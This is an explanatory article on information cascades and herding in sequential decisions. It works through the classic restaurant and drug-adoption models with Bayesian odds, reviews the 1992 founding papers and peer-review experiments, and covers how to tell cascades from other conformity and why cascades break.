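# Information cascades and herding in sequential expert opinion

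## Learning from what other people choose

In an information cascade, people rationally take the same action whatever their private evidence suggests, because earlier people's choices outweigh it. Economists developed the idea around 1990 to explain how sensible people, each trying to be right, can agree on a wrong answer. It applies wherever people make decisions or give opinions one after another and can see what earlier people chose, as when investors buy shares, doctors take up a treatment, referees judge a manuscript, or experts give their views around a table. It is part of the study of social learning, or how people change their beliefs by watching or listening to others.

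The usual example is a choice between two restaurants. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, credits it to an anonymous referee. Restaurants A and B are next to each other, and a hundred people who have tried neither arrive one at a time. They all start out believing there is a 51 percent chance that A is better and a 49 percent chance that B is. Each person also has one piece of private evidence, such as a friend's tip. All the tips are equally reliable, and any of them may be wrong. New arrivals can see which restaurant earlier ones chose, but not what tips they had. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first.

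That person goes to A. The second person has a tip for B but infers that the first must have had one for A. The two tips cancel, so the second person follows the slight general lean towards A and eats there too. Someone with a tip for A would have made the same choice, so the third person learns nothing from it and faces the same problem as the second, as does everyone after them. All hundred eat at A, although anyone who could pool the tips would be practically certain that B is better.

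In the theory, the state is the fact that people are trying to judge, here which restaurant is better. A tip is a private signal, evidence that one person has and others cannot see directly. Its signal precision, written p, is the probability, above one half, that it points to the true state. The action is the visible choice of restaurant, from which everyone else must infer the signal. The public belief is the probability that an observer would assign to a given state after seeing all the earlier actions and nothing else.

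### Weighing signals with odds

How far should a signal move a person's belief? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 60 percent means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, the rule is a single multiplication:

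odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The strength of the evidence depends only on this ratio. If one medical test comes out positive for 90 percent of sick people and 30 percent of healthy ones, and another for 60 percent and 20 percent, a positive result from either is equally strong evidence, as Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* points out. Either result multiplies the odds of sickness by three.

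A tip with precision 0.6 favors the better restaurant with probability 0.6, so a diner gets a tip for B with probability 0.6 if B is better and 0.4 if A is better. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, so a tip for B multiplies the odds on B by 1.5. A diner who starts at even odds moves to odds of 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent. A second tip for B raises the odds to 2.25, or 69 percent. A tip for A multiplies the odds on B by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so one tip for each restaurant returns the diner to even odds.

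Only the difference between the two counts therefore matters. Two tips for B and none for A give B the same 69 percent probability as fifty-two for B and fifty for A. A lead of ten raises the probability to about 98 percent. Multiplying this way assumes that the signals are independent once the state is fixed, meaning that one person's error does not make another's more likely. Two diners who rely on the same review therefore count as one signal.

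With p at 0.6, the hundred diners' choices reveal far less than their tips would. Someone who could read every tip would find B ahead by ninety-eight, which puts the odds on B at more than 10<sup>17</sup> to one. The observer across the street sees the first diner enter A and multiplies the prior odds of 51/49 by 1.5, which gives a 61 percent probability that A is better. The public belief stays at 61 percent after the other ninety-nine diners enter A, because none of their choices depended on a tip.

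### What an action leaves out

A person's choice gives only a rough indication of the evidence behind it. A diner who is 52 percent sure that restaurant A is better makes the same choice as one who is 99 percent sure, or one who is merely following the crowd. Banerjee writes that choices are not always "sufficient statistics" for the information people have, meaning that a later person cannot always work out the evidence from the choice.

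People can sometimes learn what others know from what they choose. Banerjee describes a variant in which people estimate a quantity and take turns announcing a best guess, which can be any number. Each new signal shifts the guess a little, so later people can recover the signal from the shift, and the guesses converge on the truth. Problems arise when the available choices are too few or too coarse to reflect what people know. In Banerjee's example, machines come in only a few sizes. Much expert opinion also reaches the public in coarse categories (approve or reject, worried or not worried), even where the expert could have given a number.

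Suppose the diners pinned their tips to the restaurant door before going in. The first two would still choose A. The third would see one tip for A and one for B, add their own for B, and choose B. Everyone after them would also choose B, so ninety-eight people out of a hundred would get the better meal. Even a person who went against their own evidence would leave it for others to use. When only actions are visible, that evidence is lost, and later diners cannot recover it, however carefully they reason.

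Relying on other people's choices can lead to serious losses. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), mentions research on transplant patients who refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them. The later patients see the refusal but not the reason for it, which may have been a doubt about the organ or something that mattered only to the earlier patient. According to the survey, employers make a similar inference when they read a gap in a résumé as a sign that other employers turned the applicant down.

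Once people can see earlier choices, order matters too. If the hundred diners chose without seeing each other, ninety-nine would go to B and one to A in any order. If they can see earlier choices, and the diner whose tip favors A moves from first place to second, the first diner goes to B, the second to A, and the other ninety-eight to B. If that diner is third or later, all hundred go to B, including the one whose tip was for A. The same hundred tips can therefore produce results ranging from unanimity for A to unanimity for B, depending on one diner's place in the queue.

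Giving the first person slightly better evidence can also make later choices worse. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) consider a queue in which everyone except the first person has the same signal precision. Suppose the state starts at even odds and the others have a precision of 0.60. If the first person's precision is 0.61, their choice shifts the odds by a factor of 1.56, which outweighs the factor of 1.5 from a contrary signal. Everyone therefore follows the first person, and the whole sequence rests on one signal. If the first person's precision is 0.59, their choice shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.44, so the second person relies on their own signal and the third has two people's evidence to use. Everyone from third place onward does better behind the slightly less accurate leader. They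 concede that it is often unrealistic for the first person to settle everything, and that a milder result would hold more generally, in which early people have outsized influence.

### Referees who know about an earlier rejection

Bikhchandani and his co-authors opened with an example from academic publishing. A referee at a second journal learns that the first journal rejected a paper. Since no referee can judge quality perfectly, this news should make the second referee more inclined to reject it, and a third referee who hears of two rejections should be more inclined still. The state is whether the paper is good, the private signal is the referee's own reading, and the action is the verdict. Because one acceptance ends the process, only agreement to reject can build up. The authors wondered whether a good paper could become unpublishable this way.

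*Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested the first step of that story in a randomized trial. In it, 133 novice reviewers, mostly master's and junior doctoral students from leading American universities, assessed 19 machine learning papers. Some learned before reading that a similar venue had already rejected the paper. Those reviewers gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30).

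Stelmakh and colleagues call this lowering of scores a bias. On the 1992 argument, some of it may be ordinary inference, since a reviewer who believes the notice has learned something about the paper. How much an earlier rejection should count depends on how precisely it indicates the paper's quality. The precision is probably low, since they cite several experiments in which reviewers of the same manuscript agreed very little. The trial cannot show whether reviewers adjusted their scores sensibly or too much. A lower score is also not enough to show a cascade, because in a cascade reviewers' verdicts would no longer depend on their own reading at all.

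The paper also warns against extending the result beyond novices. The theory gives a reason for caution, because people with weaker evidence of their own should rely more on what others decided, so an experienced reviewer might well be influenced less.

Conferences differ in what they pass on about a paper's earlier rejection. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors resubmitting a rejected paper to declare what they had since changed. IJCAI, another large AI conference, made authors attach the old reviews in full. A full review is closer to a signal than a bare rejection, which is only an action, because a new referee can check whether the reviewer's complaint holds.

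### The three papers of 1992

Sociologists and anthropologists had modelled social influence for decades before economists did, but mostly with mechanical rules for how one person's opinion affects another's. Economists let the people in their models reason. Three papers published in 1992 set out the theory. Banerjee already had a version in 1989, as did Ivo Welch, and parts of Welch's draft went into his joint paper with Sushil Bikhchandani and David Hirshleifer.

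Banerjee asked why it makes sense to do what everyone else is doing, and what harm it does. People pick schools by their popularity, voters drift towards whoever leads the polls, and academics work on whatever topic is "hot". Other accounts of such behaviour relied on some gain from being in the majority, or on managers trying to convince an employer of their judgement. Banerjee showed that wasteful herding can arise without either, among people who care only about being right. He called the cause the "herd externality". The second person to choose does well by following the first, but this hides private information that everyone later in the queue could have used. People who did not yet know their place in the queue might therefore all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

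Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch set out to explain both why people conform and why conformity is fragile. They argued that existing theories explained conformity but not how easily settled behaviour can change. Punishment of deviants, practical advantages in doing what others do, and a taste for conformity can each keep people behaving alike, but they make the behaviour harder to change as more people adopt it. Free communication should lead people to the right answer, so it doesn't explain why many people make the same mistake. Unmarried couples who lived together caused scandal in the 1950s, for example, but by the 1980s hardly anyone noticed. They proposed that people settle on the same behaviour because of very little information, so a little more can change it.

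*Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades* (Welch, 1992) deals with a narrower problem, the pricing of initial public offerings. When an underwriter sells shares to one investor after another, later investors can learn from whether earlier ones bought. The model predicts that offerings succeed or fail quickly, and that companies may deliberately set a low price to rule out failure. In the model, the underwriter also has a motive to spread sales across groups of investors that have little contact with each other.

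Banerjee used the term "herd" and the other two papers used "cascade" for nearly the same idea, but the two terms have since taken on different meanings.

An outsider faces the same difficulty in all three settings. Someone who arrives late sees a hundred people in restaurant A and nobody in B. If the diners had chosen without seeing each other, this would be overwhelming evidence for A. But they did see each other, and their choices rest on one tip. The head count is the same in both cases, so when people give their opinions in turn, the size of the majority doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

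## The basic cascade model, step by step

In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues published a model simple enough to show exactly how much evidence a majority of this kind contains. Their later survey uses a close variant as its benchmark.

In a simple example of the model, doctors decide one at a time whether to adopt a new drug. The state is whether the drug works, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start. Each doctor has one private signal, such as how a single patient fared on the drug. The signal is positive or negative and is correct with probability p. The signals are independent given the state. Adopting has a payoff of one half if the drug works and minus one half if it doesn't, while rejecting has a payoff of zero, so a doctor should adopt when the drug is more likely than not to work. The doctors choose in a fixed, known order. Each sees every earlier decision but none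 of the signals behind it, and nobody finds out whether the drug works until everyone has chosen. All the doctors reason correctly, and they all know that the others do too.

In what follows p is 0.6, so each signal again multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5.

A doctor whose evidence is evenly balanced has no reason to prefer either action, so the model needs a rule for ties. In the 1992 paper, the doctor tosses a coin. In a revised version of their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues have the doctor follow the private signal instead. The second rule is easier to start with because it makes the arithmetic simpler.

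### The first four people

The first doctor has only their own signal, so they adopt if it is positive and reject if it is negative. Everyone can therefore infer that signal from the choice.

If the first doctor adopts, the second starts from odds of 1.5. A positive signal raises the odds to 2.25, and the second doctor adopts. A negative signal brings them back to 1, and the second doctor rejects under the tie rule. The second doctor's choice, like the first's, therefore reveals the signal behind it.

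If the first two doctors have both adopted the drug, the third starts from odds of 2.25 that it works. A positive signal raises the odds to 3.375, a probability of 77 percent, while a negative signal lowers them to 1.5, which is still a probability of 60 percent. The third doctor adopts either way, so a cascade has begun.

The fourth doctor can work all this out and so learns nothing from the third doctor's choice. The odds are still 2.25, so the fourth doctor and every later one face the same decision as the third. By the same reasoning, two rejections at the start lead everyone after them to reject.

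If the first two doctors disagree, their signals cancel and the odds return to 1. The third and fourth doctors are then in the same positions as the first and second. A contrary signal can cancel a lead of one but not a lead of two, so a cascade starts as soon as one action leads by two.

The 1992 paper argues that the doctors could not go on using their own signals forever. The argument also covers signals with more than two possible values, as long as the number of values is finite and none is conclusive. If people kept acting on their signals, someone far enough down the line could infer the state almost with certainty from the earlier choices. Their own signal would then hardly matter, and they would ignore it.

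### How often a cascade is right

To find the chance that a cascade is right, take the doctors in pairs and suppose that the drug works. Both members of the first pair get a positive signal with probability p², or 0.36, which starts a correct cascade. Both get a negative signal with probability (1−p)², or 0.16, which starts a wrong one. With probability 2p(1−p), or 0.48, their signals differ and the next pair starts afresh. Adding up the chances that a correct cascade starts with the first pair, the second pair and so on gives

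p² + 2p(1−p) × p² + [2p(1−p)]² × p² + … = p² / (p² + (1−p)²)

At p = 0.6 this is 0.36/0.52, or about 69 percent. The calculation is the same if the drug doesn't work, with the signals reversed.

At p = 0.6, each pair has a 52 percent chance of starting a cascade, so a cascade takes 1.92 pairs on average, or about 3.8 people. Weaker evidence barely delays it, since the average stays below four people however close p is to one half. At p = 0.6, the chance that twenty doctors choose without starting a cascade is about 1 in 1,500.

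With the coin, a second doctor who has a negative signal after an adoption adopts half the time anyway. If the drug works, the first two doctors now both adopt with probability p(p+1)/2, or 0.48, and both reject with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2, or 0.28. They differ with probability p(1−p), or 0.24. The chance that a cascade is correct is the first of these numbers divided by the chance that a pair starts any cascade, which is 1−p+p²:

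p(p+1) / (2(1−p+p²))

At p = 0.6 this is 0.48/0.76, or about 63 percent. Cascades start sooner under this rule, after about 2.6 people, but are less reliable because the second adoption may reflect only a coin toss. A doctor who ignored everyone else would be right 60 percent of the time, so watching the others adds only about three percentage points.

If 101 doctors pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be right about 98 percent of the time. The gap between pooling and a cascade depends heavily on how good the signals are:

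| Signal precision (chance that one doctor alone is right) | Cascade right, if ties go to the private signal | Cascade right, if a coin settles ties | Majority of 101 pooled signals right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 60% | 57% | 84% |
| 0.60 | 69% | 63% | 98% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 99% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Changing the tie rule moves the result by six percentage points at p = 0.6, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates for a real group. Under either rule, though, a cascade built on weak signals is much closer in accuracy to a single doctor than to the pooled group. A cascade does little harm when one person's evidence is already very good.

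### What a hundred matching choices are worth

Suppose an outsider arrives after a hundred doctors have all adopted the drug. Because the doctors watched each other, only the first two adoptions depended on a signal, and the other 98 add no information. The odds that the drug works are therefore 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69 percent. With the coin, they are only about 1.7 to 1. If each doctor had decided alone, the odds would be 1.5<sup>100</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>, to 1.

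Some dissent in the tally wouldn't necessarily weaken the evidence. Suppose the first ten doctors decide in five pairs, with one doctor in each pair adopting and the other not, and the remaining ninety all adopt. The tally is 95 to 5, but the split pairs cancel out, and the next two adoptions again put the odds at 2.25. Under the first tie rule, any cascade of adoptions leaves the odds at 2.25, whatever the tally.

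In the MIT lecture *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior*, Wolitzky (2022) points out that rational people don't grow more convinced as a herd gets longer, because they understand that the later choices carry no information. In the example, doctors with a positive signal remain 77 percent sure that the drug works and those with a negative signal remain 60 percent sure, however many have adopted. An outsider who could ask the doctors for probabilities instead of decisions could tell which signal each one had and count the signals.

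If the drug doesn't work but the first two doctors happened to get positive signals, then on average about 59 of the other 98 will have evidence against it, but they will all adopt it anyway.

### The information externality

A third doctor who has a negative signal after two adoptions is right to adopt, since adopting has a 60 percent chance of being correct, against 40 percent for rejecting. But this choice harms everyone who decides later, and the doctor has no reason to take that harm into account. Banerjee calls this side effect the herd externality, and later work calls it an information externality.

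It is hard to get rid of because the person who reveals a signal bears the whole loss, while the benefits are small and spread over many people. Suppose the third doctor acted on the negative signal. The fourth doctor would gain nothing, because even a second negative signal would only make the count two against two. The fifth doctor might choose better, but only if the third, fourth and fifth signals were all negative. The third doctor would be 20 percentage points less likely to be right, and most of the benefit would go to people much later in the line.

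Banerjee's idea of hiding early choices can still be well worth using in a large group. Suppose there are a hundred doctors with p at 0.6, and the first 21 decide without seeing each other's choices. Each of the 21 is right 60 percent of the time, less than ten percentage points below what they would achieve in the ordinary sequence. The majority among them is right about 83 percent of the time, and the remaining 79 doctors can do at least that well by following it. On average, at least 77 of the hundred then choose correctly, compared with no more than about 69 in the ordinary sequence.

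In a long line, only a small share of choices need to be independent for others to learn the state. Wolitzky considers a line in which every hundredth person sees only their own signal, and everyone knows who these people are. Their choices always reveal their signals, so the rest can eventually learn the state from them alone. The literature calls them "sacrificial lambs" because they help others learn but can't learn from others' choices themselves.

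### Six premises

The model assumes that the available actions are coarse, signals have limited strength, people's reasons stay hidden, people act in a fixed order, everyone wants the same thing, and everyone knows that the others reason correctly. Dropping any of these six assumptions can stop the cascade or change its character.

The assumption of coarse actions is the easiest to remove. If the doctors stated probabilities, like the numerical guesses in Banerjee's variant, the third doctor would say 0.77 or 0.60 after two positive signals, depending on the third signal, and no cascade would start.

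Adding only a few options can make things worse, however. In the 2021 version of their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues let people choose 0, 1/2 or 1 as their estimate of a state that is either 0 or 1, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. At p = 0.6, a first person who follows their signal and chooses 0 or 1 can expect a penalty of 0.4, while 1/2 carries a certain penalty of 0.25. The first person therefore chooses 1/2 whatever the signal, and so does everyone else, so their choices reveal nothing about their signals. The same thing happens in the survey's own example, where p = 0.7, but having five evenly spaced options instead of three cuts the typical error there from 0.5 to below 0.2. At p = 0.6, even five options would not help, because someone who is 60 percent sure is closer to 1/2 than to 3/4.

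The limit on signal strength matters because it lets the public belief outweigh any signal a person could receive. Wolitzky removes the limit by labelling the two states 0 and 1 and giving each person a number that usually equals the state but is sometimes one too high or one too low. A −1 proves that the state is 0, and a 2 proves that it is 1. If the number is exact 60 percent of the time and the errors are equally likely in each direction, one person in five gets proof. A wrong herd then lasts only until someone with proof arrives, provided that later people interpret that person's surprising choice as a sign of expertise rather than a mistake. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed more generally that wrong herds can arise only when signal strength has a limit.

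The model assumes that people see earlier actions but not the reasons behind them. If five doctors' signals are positive, positive, negative, negative and negative, all five adopt when they can see only earlier actions, but the last two reject when they can see earlier signals too. Experts often publish their reasons, but Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people often leave some out, especially those they got from someone else. They also show that wrong cascades can form and last when people see only some of the earlier signals, because this is much like everyone having a slightly better signal of their own.

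When people can choose when to act, agreement may rest on even less evidence than in the basic model. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 1997 model by Zhang in which signals differ in precision and each person knows only their own signal's precision. Waiting reduces the benefit of acting but lets people learn from others. Those with the best evidence have the least to gain from waiting, so everyone holds back until the person with the most precise signal moves, and then all the others follow at once. The resulting cascade reflects only one signal. If that signal had a precision of 0.65, the group would be right 65 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a fixed order with signals of precision 0.6.

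Differences in what people want can stop learning in another way. The published version of Smith and Sørensen's paper, *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000), considers people who don't all prefer the same action in a given state. Ohio State lecture notes of the same title use the example of drivers in Texas, 70 percent of whom are going to Houston and 30 percent to Dallas. In one state, the high road is best for Houston and the low road for Dallas, and in the other state it is the reverse. Drivers can't see where others are going. If they knew the state, the share on the high road would be 70 percent in one case and 30 percent in the other, so the traffic would reveal the state. At some intermediate level of public belief, however, the same share may take the high road in both states. The traffic then carries no information about the state, so drivers learn nothing more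 from each other. Smith and Sørensen call this "confounded learning". It differs from a cascade in that people still use their own signals.

Differences in taste can also help reveal the state. In *Social Learning with Private and Common Values*, Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers (2003) gave each person a private preference between the actions, on top of the shared question of which is better. Under weak conditions, the sequence of choices then always eventually reveals the state. An intuitive reason is that some people's tastes will nearly offset the influence of earlier choices, so their choices will depend on their signals. This may take a long time, though, and the public belief can strongly favor the wrong state before it suddenly shifts.

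Finally, mistakes in reasoning can improve the outcome. Bikhchandani and colleagues imagine that the first ten people greatly overrate their own signals and that everyone else knows this. All ten act on their signals, so ten signals become public instead of two. At p = 0.6, the eventual cascade would then be right about 77 percent of the time, up from 69 percent. The survey also covers models with the opposite mistake, in which people treat each earlier choice as if it had been made independently. In the doctors' case, this would not change any decisions, but the doctors would grow more confident with every adoption. The last doctors would be almost as confident as the outsider who mistook a hundred adoptions for a hundred independent signals.

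## Telling a cascade from other kinds of agreement

A doctor who adopts a drug after seeing others adopt it may or may not be in a cascade. The doctor is in one if, having seen the same choices by others, they would have adopted the drug even with the opposite private signal.

A person's choice can agree with their own evidence without depending on it. In the basic model, a third doctor who adopts after two others have adopted, and whose own patient did well, seems to be following the evidence, but would have adopted even if the patient had done badly. If the drug works and p is 0.6, about 60 percent of the doctors in a cascade of adoptions have evidence that agrees with their choice.

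People can also disregard their private evidence for reasons unrelated to learning. A motorist in France drives on the right even if they privately think the left is safer. In a cascade, earlier choices matter only as evidence about the state. If the third doctor found out that the first two had tossed coins, the doctor would ignore their adoptions and go back to the private signal. The motorist would still have to drive on the right even after finding out that everyone else had chosen that side by a coin toss.

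### Herds without cascades

A herd forms when everyone from some point on takes the same action. It is also a cascade if they would have taken that action whatever their private signals had been. The two occur together in the basic model, but Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that a herd can form without a cascade ever starting.

The Ohio State lecture notes on their paper give an example in which investors decide in turn whether to back a project that is equally likely to gain or lose one unit. Each investor has a private signal between 0 and 1, and higher values favor the project. Taken alone, even the highest signal makes the project only 67 percent likely to gain, and the lowest still leaves it 40 percent likely.

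The first investor declines if their signal is below 1/2. If the first invests, the second declines only if their signal is below 1/6. The cutoff falls to 1/22 for the third investor after two investments, and to 1/86 for the fourth after three, but it never reaches zero. The public belief that the project is good rises from 50 percent to 57, then 59, and approaches 60, the level at which even the worst signal would no longer deter anyone. Because the belief never reaches that level, a low enough signal would still have made any of these investors decline.

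A herd is certain to form, and it may be wrong. Investors reject a good project one time in four and back a bad one half the time. If someone declines after a long run of investments, the public belief that the project is good immediately drops back to about 50 percent, because only a very bad signal could explain the choice.

The fourth investment in a row raises the odds that the project is good by less than one percent, so an outsider who only counts investments learns hardly more from it than from a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out in their survey that no data could show whether very strong signals are extremely rare or don't exist at all. In practice, it is therefore more useful to ask how much people's choices depended on their own evidence than whether they depended on it at all.

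### Other reasons to agree

People with the same public evidence often act alike without influencing each other. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) give the example of a sudden rise in interest rates, which makes shares less attractive and leads many investors to sell. They call this "spurious herding" because the investors would have sold without knowing what anyone else was doing. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticized empirical research for treating clusters of trades as herd behavior, although a common reaction to a public announcement could also produce them.

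Sometimes people gain from acting alike because other people's choices change what an option is worth, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. Economists call this a positive payoff externality. A bank run combines it with learning, as Bikhchandani and colleagues noted in 1992. Each withdrawal leaves less money for the remaining depositors, so they have a reason to hurry even if the bank was sound. The withdrawal may also be a sign that someone knows the bank is in trouble.

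Pressure to conform comes from the prospect of punishment for standing out. In the experiments reported in *Strategic Conformity or Anti-Conformity to Avoid Punishment and Attract Reward* (2024), that prospect made people conform more, while the prospect of reward made them conform less. Pressure can be hard to tell from learning. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, people in a group judged the lengths of lines, and some went along with a majority that was clearly wrong. They may have given in to social pressure, or, as the 1992 paper notes, they may have taken the other answers as evidence about the lines. If they did not believe their own answers, they were engaging in preference falsification.

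In reputational herding, people agree with others to look competent. A fund manager may buy what other managers are buying, even if he or she privately thinks the investment is poor, because employers forgive a shared mistake more readily than a lone one.

### Three hard cases

Someone at an upstairs window sees twenty people in the street open umbrellas within a few seconds. Each of them probably felt rain, but in a light drizzle some may have felt nothing and copied the people around them. The onlooker can't tell how many felt the rain themselves.

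Suppose ten doctors adopt a drug soon after a large trial puts the odds that it works at 20 to 1. Each doctor's own experience is as weak a signal as before, with p at 0.6. A doctor with a bad experience would still put the odds at about 13 to 1, so all ten adopt the drug regardless of how their own patients fared. Reversing their private signals would not change their decisions, but neither would preventing them from seeing each other's decisions. Their agreement rests on one piece of evidence, as it might in a cascade, but that evidence is much stronger than the 2.25 to 1 behind a cascade in the basic model.

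The doctors may also have doubts about the trial. Bikhchandani and Sharma point out that even when all the relevant information is public, each person's assessment of its quality is private. Perhaps all ten doctors checked the trial's methods, or perhaps two did and the other eight relied on those two. The adoptions alone don't show which happened.

Suppose a committee votes 12 to 0 for a proposal after its chair speaks in favor. The proposal is equally likely to be good or bad at the start, the chair's judgment is right 70 percent of the time, and each of the other eleven members is right 60 percent of the time. If all twelve voted on their own independent judgment, the odds that the proposal is good are about 200 to 1. If the eleven simply followed the chair, the odds are 2.3 to 1, whether they trusted the chair's judgment, feared the chair or wanted to show a united front.

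If the proposal is good, twelve independent judgments of this quality would all favor it only about one time in 400, so something probably linked the unanimous votes. That could be a cascade, but it could also be a convincing report that everyone read before the meeting.

### The reflection problem

More observations of the same kind generally do not reveal why members of a group act alike, as the economist Charles Manski showed in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991). Manski calls it an endogenous effect when a group's behavior influences its members, and a correlated effect when members act alike because they have similar characteristics or face similar circumstances. In a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares the difficulty, known as the reflection problem, to watching a person and a mirror image move together. However many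 movements observers see, they cannot tell from these alone whether the image causes the movements, reflects them, or responds with the person to something else.

In the simplest version of the model,

expected behavior = β × group average + γ × circumstances

Here β measures the influence of the group, and γ measures the direct effect of a person's circumstances, such as the public evidence that has reached them. The group average depends on the members' circumstances too. If everyone in a group has the same circumstances, solving for the average gives

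group average = γ / (1 − β) × circumstances

Data on behavior then determine γ/(1 − β), but not β or γ separately. Suppose that 60 percent of doctors adopt a drug in hospitals that heard about a trial, and none do elsewhere. The news may have persuaded all 60 percent directly, with no influence from colleagues (β = 0, γ = 0.6). Or its direct effect may have been only 30 percentage points, with colleagues' example adding the other 30 (β = 0.5, γ = 0.3). Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and the same data from more hospitals would not distinguish them.

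Manski also showed that researchers who don't know whose behavior people pay attention to cannot learn this from data on behavior alone, or even establish that there is any influence. If they do know, they can measure the influence only when people's circumstances are related to their group but not fully determined by it.

People who decided before they could see anyone else's choice were not copying. But a neat sequence of decisions doesn't prove copying, since ten hospitals could also act one after another because a journal reached them on different days. It also matters whether people could have seen each other's choices in time to copy them. Bikhchandani and Sharma think that deliberate herding on individual shares is unlikely, because investors rarely learn of each other's holdings soon enough.

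### Evidence that can identify a cascade

Manski (2000) concluded that research on social influence needed controlled experiments and data on people's preferences and expectations. Both can help identify a cascade.

One test is to record people's private beliefs before and after they see what others chose. In the basic model, a doctor with a negative signal starts 40 percent sure that the drug works and becomes 60 percent sure after seeing two adoptions, while a doctor who adopts only under pressure remains 40 percent sure. Bikhchandani and colleagues apply similar reasoning to American primaries. Good poll results led respondents to rate a candidate more warmly, even after researchers controlled for other factors. Tactical voting could explain why people vote for a likely winner, but not why they like the candidate more. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*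 (Kariv, 2004) uses participants' stated beliefs to separate cascades from herds.

Asking people for their independent choice first may make them stick to it. The 2024 conformity experiments avoided this by predicting each person's independent choice from their other choices. For instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

Another approach is to vary at random who sees earlier choices. Shared evidence reaches everyone, so any difference between those who see the choices and those who don't must come from seeing them. The 1992 paper describes an experiment on sage grouse, whose females tend to choose males that other females have chosen. When a stuffed female stood on an unattractive male's territory, more females entered it. The male had not changed, so the apparent choice must have attracted them. The trial in which some reviewers were told about an earlier rejection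 used the same method.

Researchers also need to know whether people's own evidence still affects what they do, because influence alone does not make a cascade. No doctor can have both a good and a bad experience with the same patient, but researchers can compare doctors who had one with doctors who had the other. Doctors with good experiences should adopt the treatment more often when they can't see earlier choices, but experience should make no difference in a cascade. Pressure to conform could produce the same pattern, so some of the doctors should choose in secret to rule it out.

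Contrary evidence can also help tell a cascade from agreement based on strong evidence. In a cascade, a doctor who alone sees a negative signal still adopts the drug. If everyone sees that signal, the odds fall from 2.25 to 1.5, and the next doctor with a negative private signal faces even odds and can reject the drug. After the large trial, the same public signal would leave the odds at about 13 to 1, and doctors would keep adopting.

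Where experiments are impossible, researchers can compare separate groups. Tonsillectomy spread without controlled studies to support it, and in 1938 some English regions had half the national rate while others had three times as much. According to the 1992 paper, the only factor investigators could implicate was "medical opinion". The regional variation fits local cascades, but doctors in each region may also have learned from the same teachers or feared the same senior colleagues.

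### Checklist

The signs below are based partly on the criteria that Bikhchandani and colleagues used in 1992 to choose their examples. Each sign could have another explanation, so they are most useful together.

| What to check | For a cascade | Against a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| What people saw before deciding | Earlier choices, but little of the evidence behind them | No earlier choices |
| Private beliefs before seeing others | Divided | Already in agreement, which suggests shared evidence |
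| Private beliefs afterwards | Closer to the majority view | Unchanged in people who switched sides publicly, which suggests pressure or reputation |
| People's own evidence | Predicts choices only when earlier choices are hidden | Still predicts choices when earlier ones are visible |
| Secret choices | Agreement continues | Dissent appears |
| Modest contrary evidence, made public | Some later people switch | Nobody switches, which suggests strong shared evidence or gains from acting alike |
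| Separate groups with the same public evidence | Settle on different answers | Settle on the same answer |

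## Why cascades break and reverse

The public belief that the drug works stays at 69 percent no matter how many doctors join a cascade of adoptions, so a cascade of a thousand doctors is no harder to break than a cascade of three.

Suppose that after a thousand adoptions a health agency publishes the outcome of one more patient, who did badly. This public signal, as reliable as each doctor's private one, lowers the public belief to 60 percent. The next doctor's choice then depends on his or her own private signal again, which ends the cascade.

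The cascade may restart with the next doctor, who has a 52 percent chance of getting a positive signal and adopting, which would return the public belief to 69 percent. Otherwise the odds return to even, as they were before anyone chose, and cascades in either direction are equally likely. Publicizing one bad outcome therefore leads the group to reject the drug about 24 percent of the time. Publicizing the outcome does more good than harm, because it overturns 42 percent of wrong cascades and only 12 percent of right ones.

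In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if publishing one more signal, like those each person receives privately, might make the next person's action depend on private evidence again. They argue that groups reach this "precarious stability" on their own, because the public belief stops changing once it slightly outweighs a single private signal. People in a fragile cascade can still be very confident. With p at 0.9, the public belief in a cascade is about 99 percent, yet one contrary public signal followed by one contrary private signal would bring a doctor back to even odds.

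### New public evidence

If a coin settles ties, the public belief in a cascade is only 63 percent, so an even weaker public signal, with a precision of 0.54, would be enough to break it.

Repeated public disclosures make a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 how often one would be under way by the time the 1,000th person chose, if each private signal had a 75 percent chance of being correct (p = 0.75). The figure was 81 percent without public signals, 86 percent with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and 98 percent with an average of ten.

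Once a cascade has begun, public evidence can only help later people, because their predecessors' choices add no new information. Before the first choice, it can do harm. A public signal of precision 0.61 has the same effect as a slightly better-informed first person, in that everyone follows it and is right 61 percent of the time instead of 69. The 1992 paper therefore expresses doubt that health authorities should always rush out weak findings. Early announcements may matter in another way when there are more than two states, because *Herding with Multiple States* (2026) shows that people's initial beliefs can then determine whether they herd at all.

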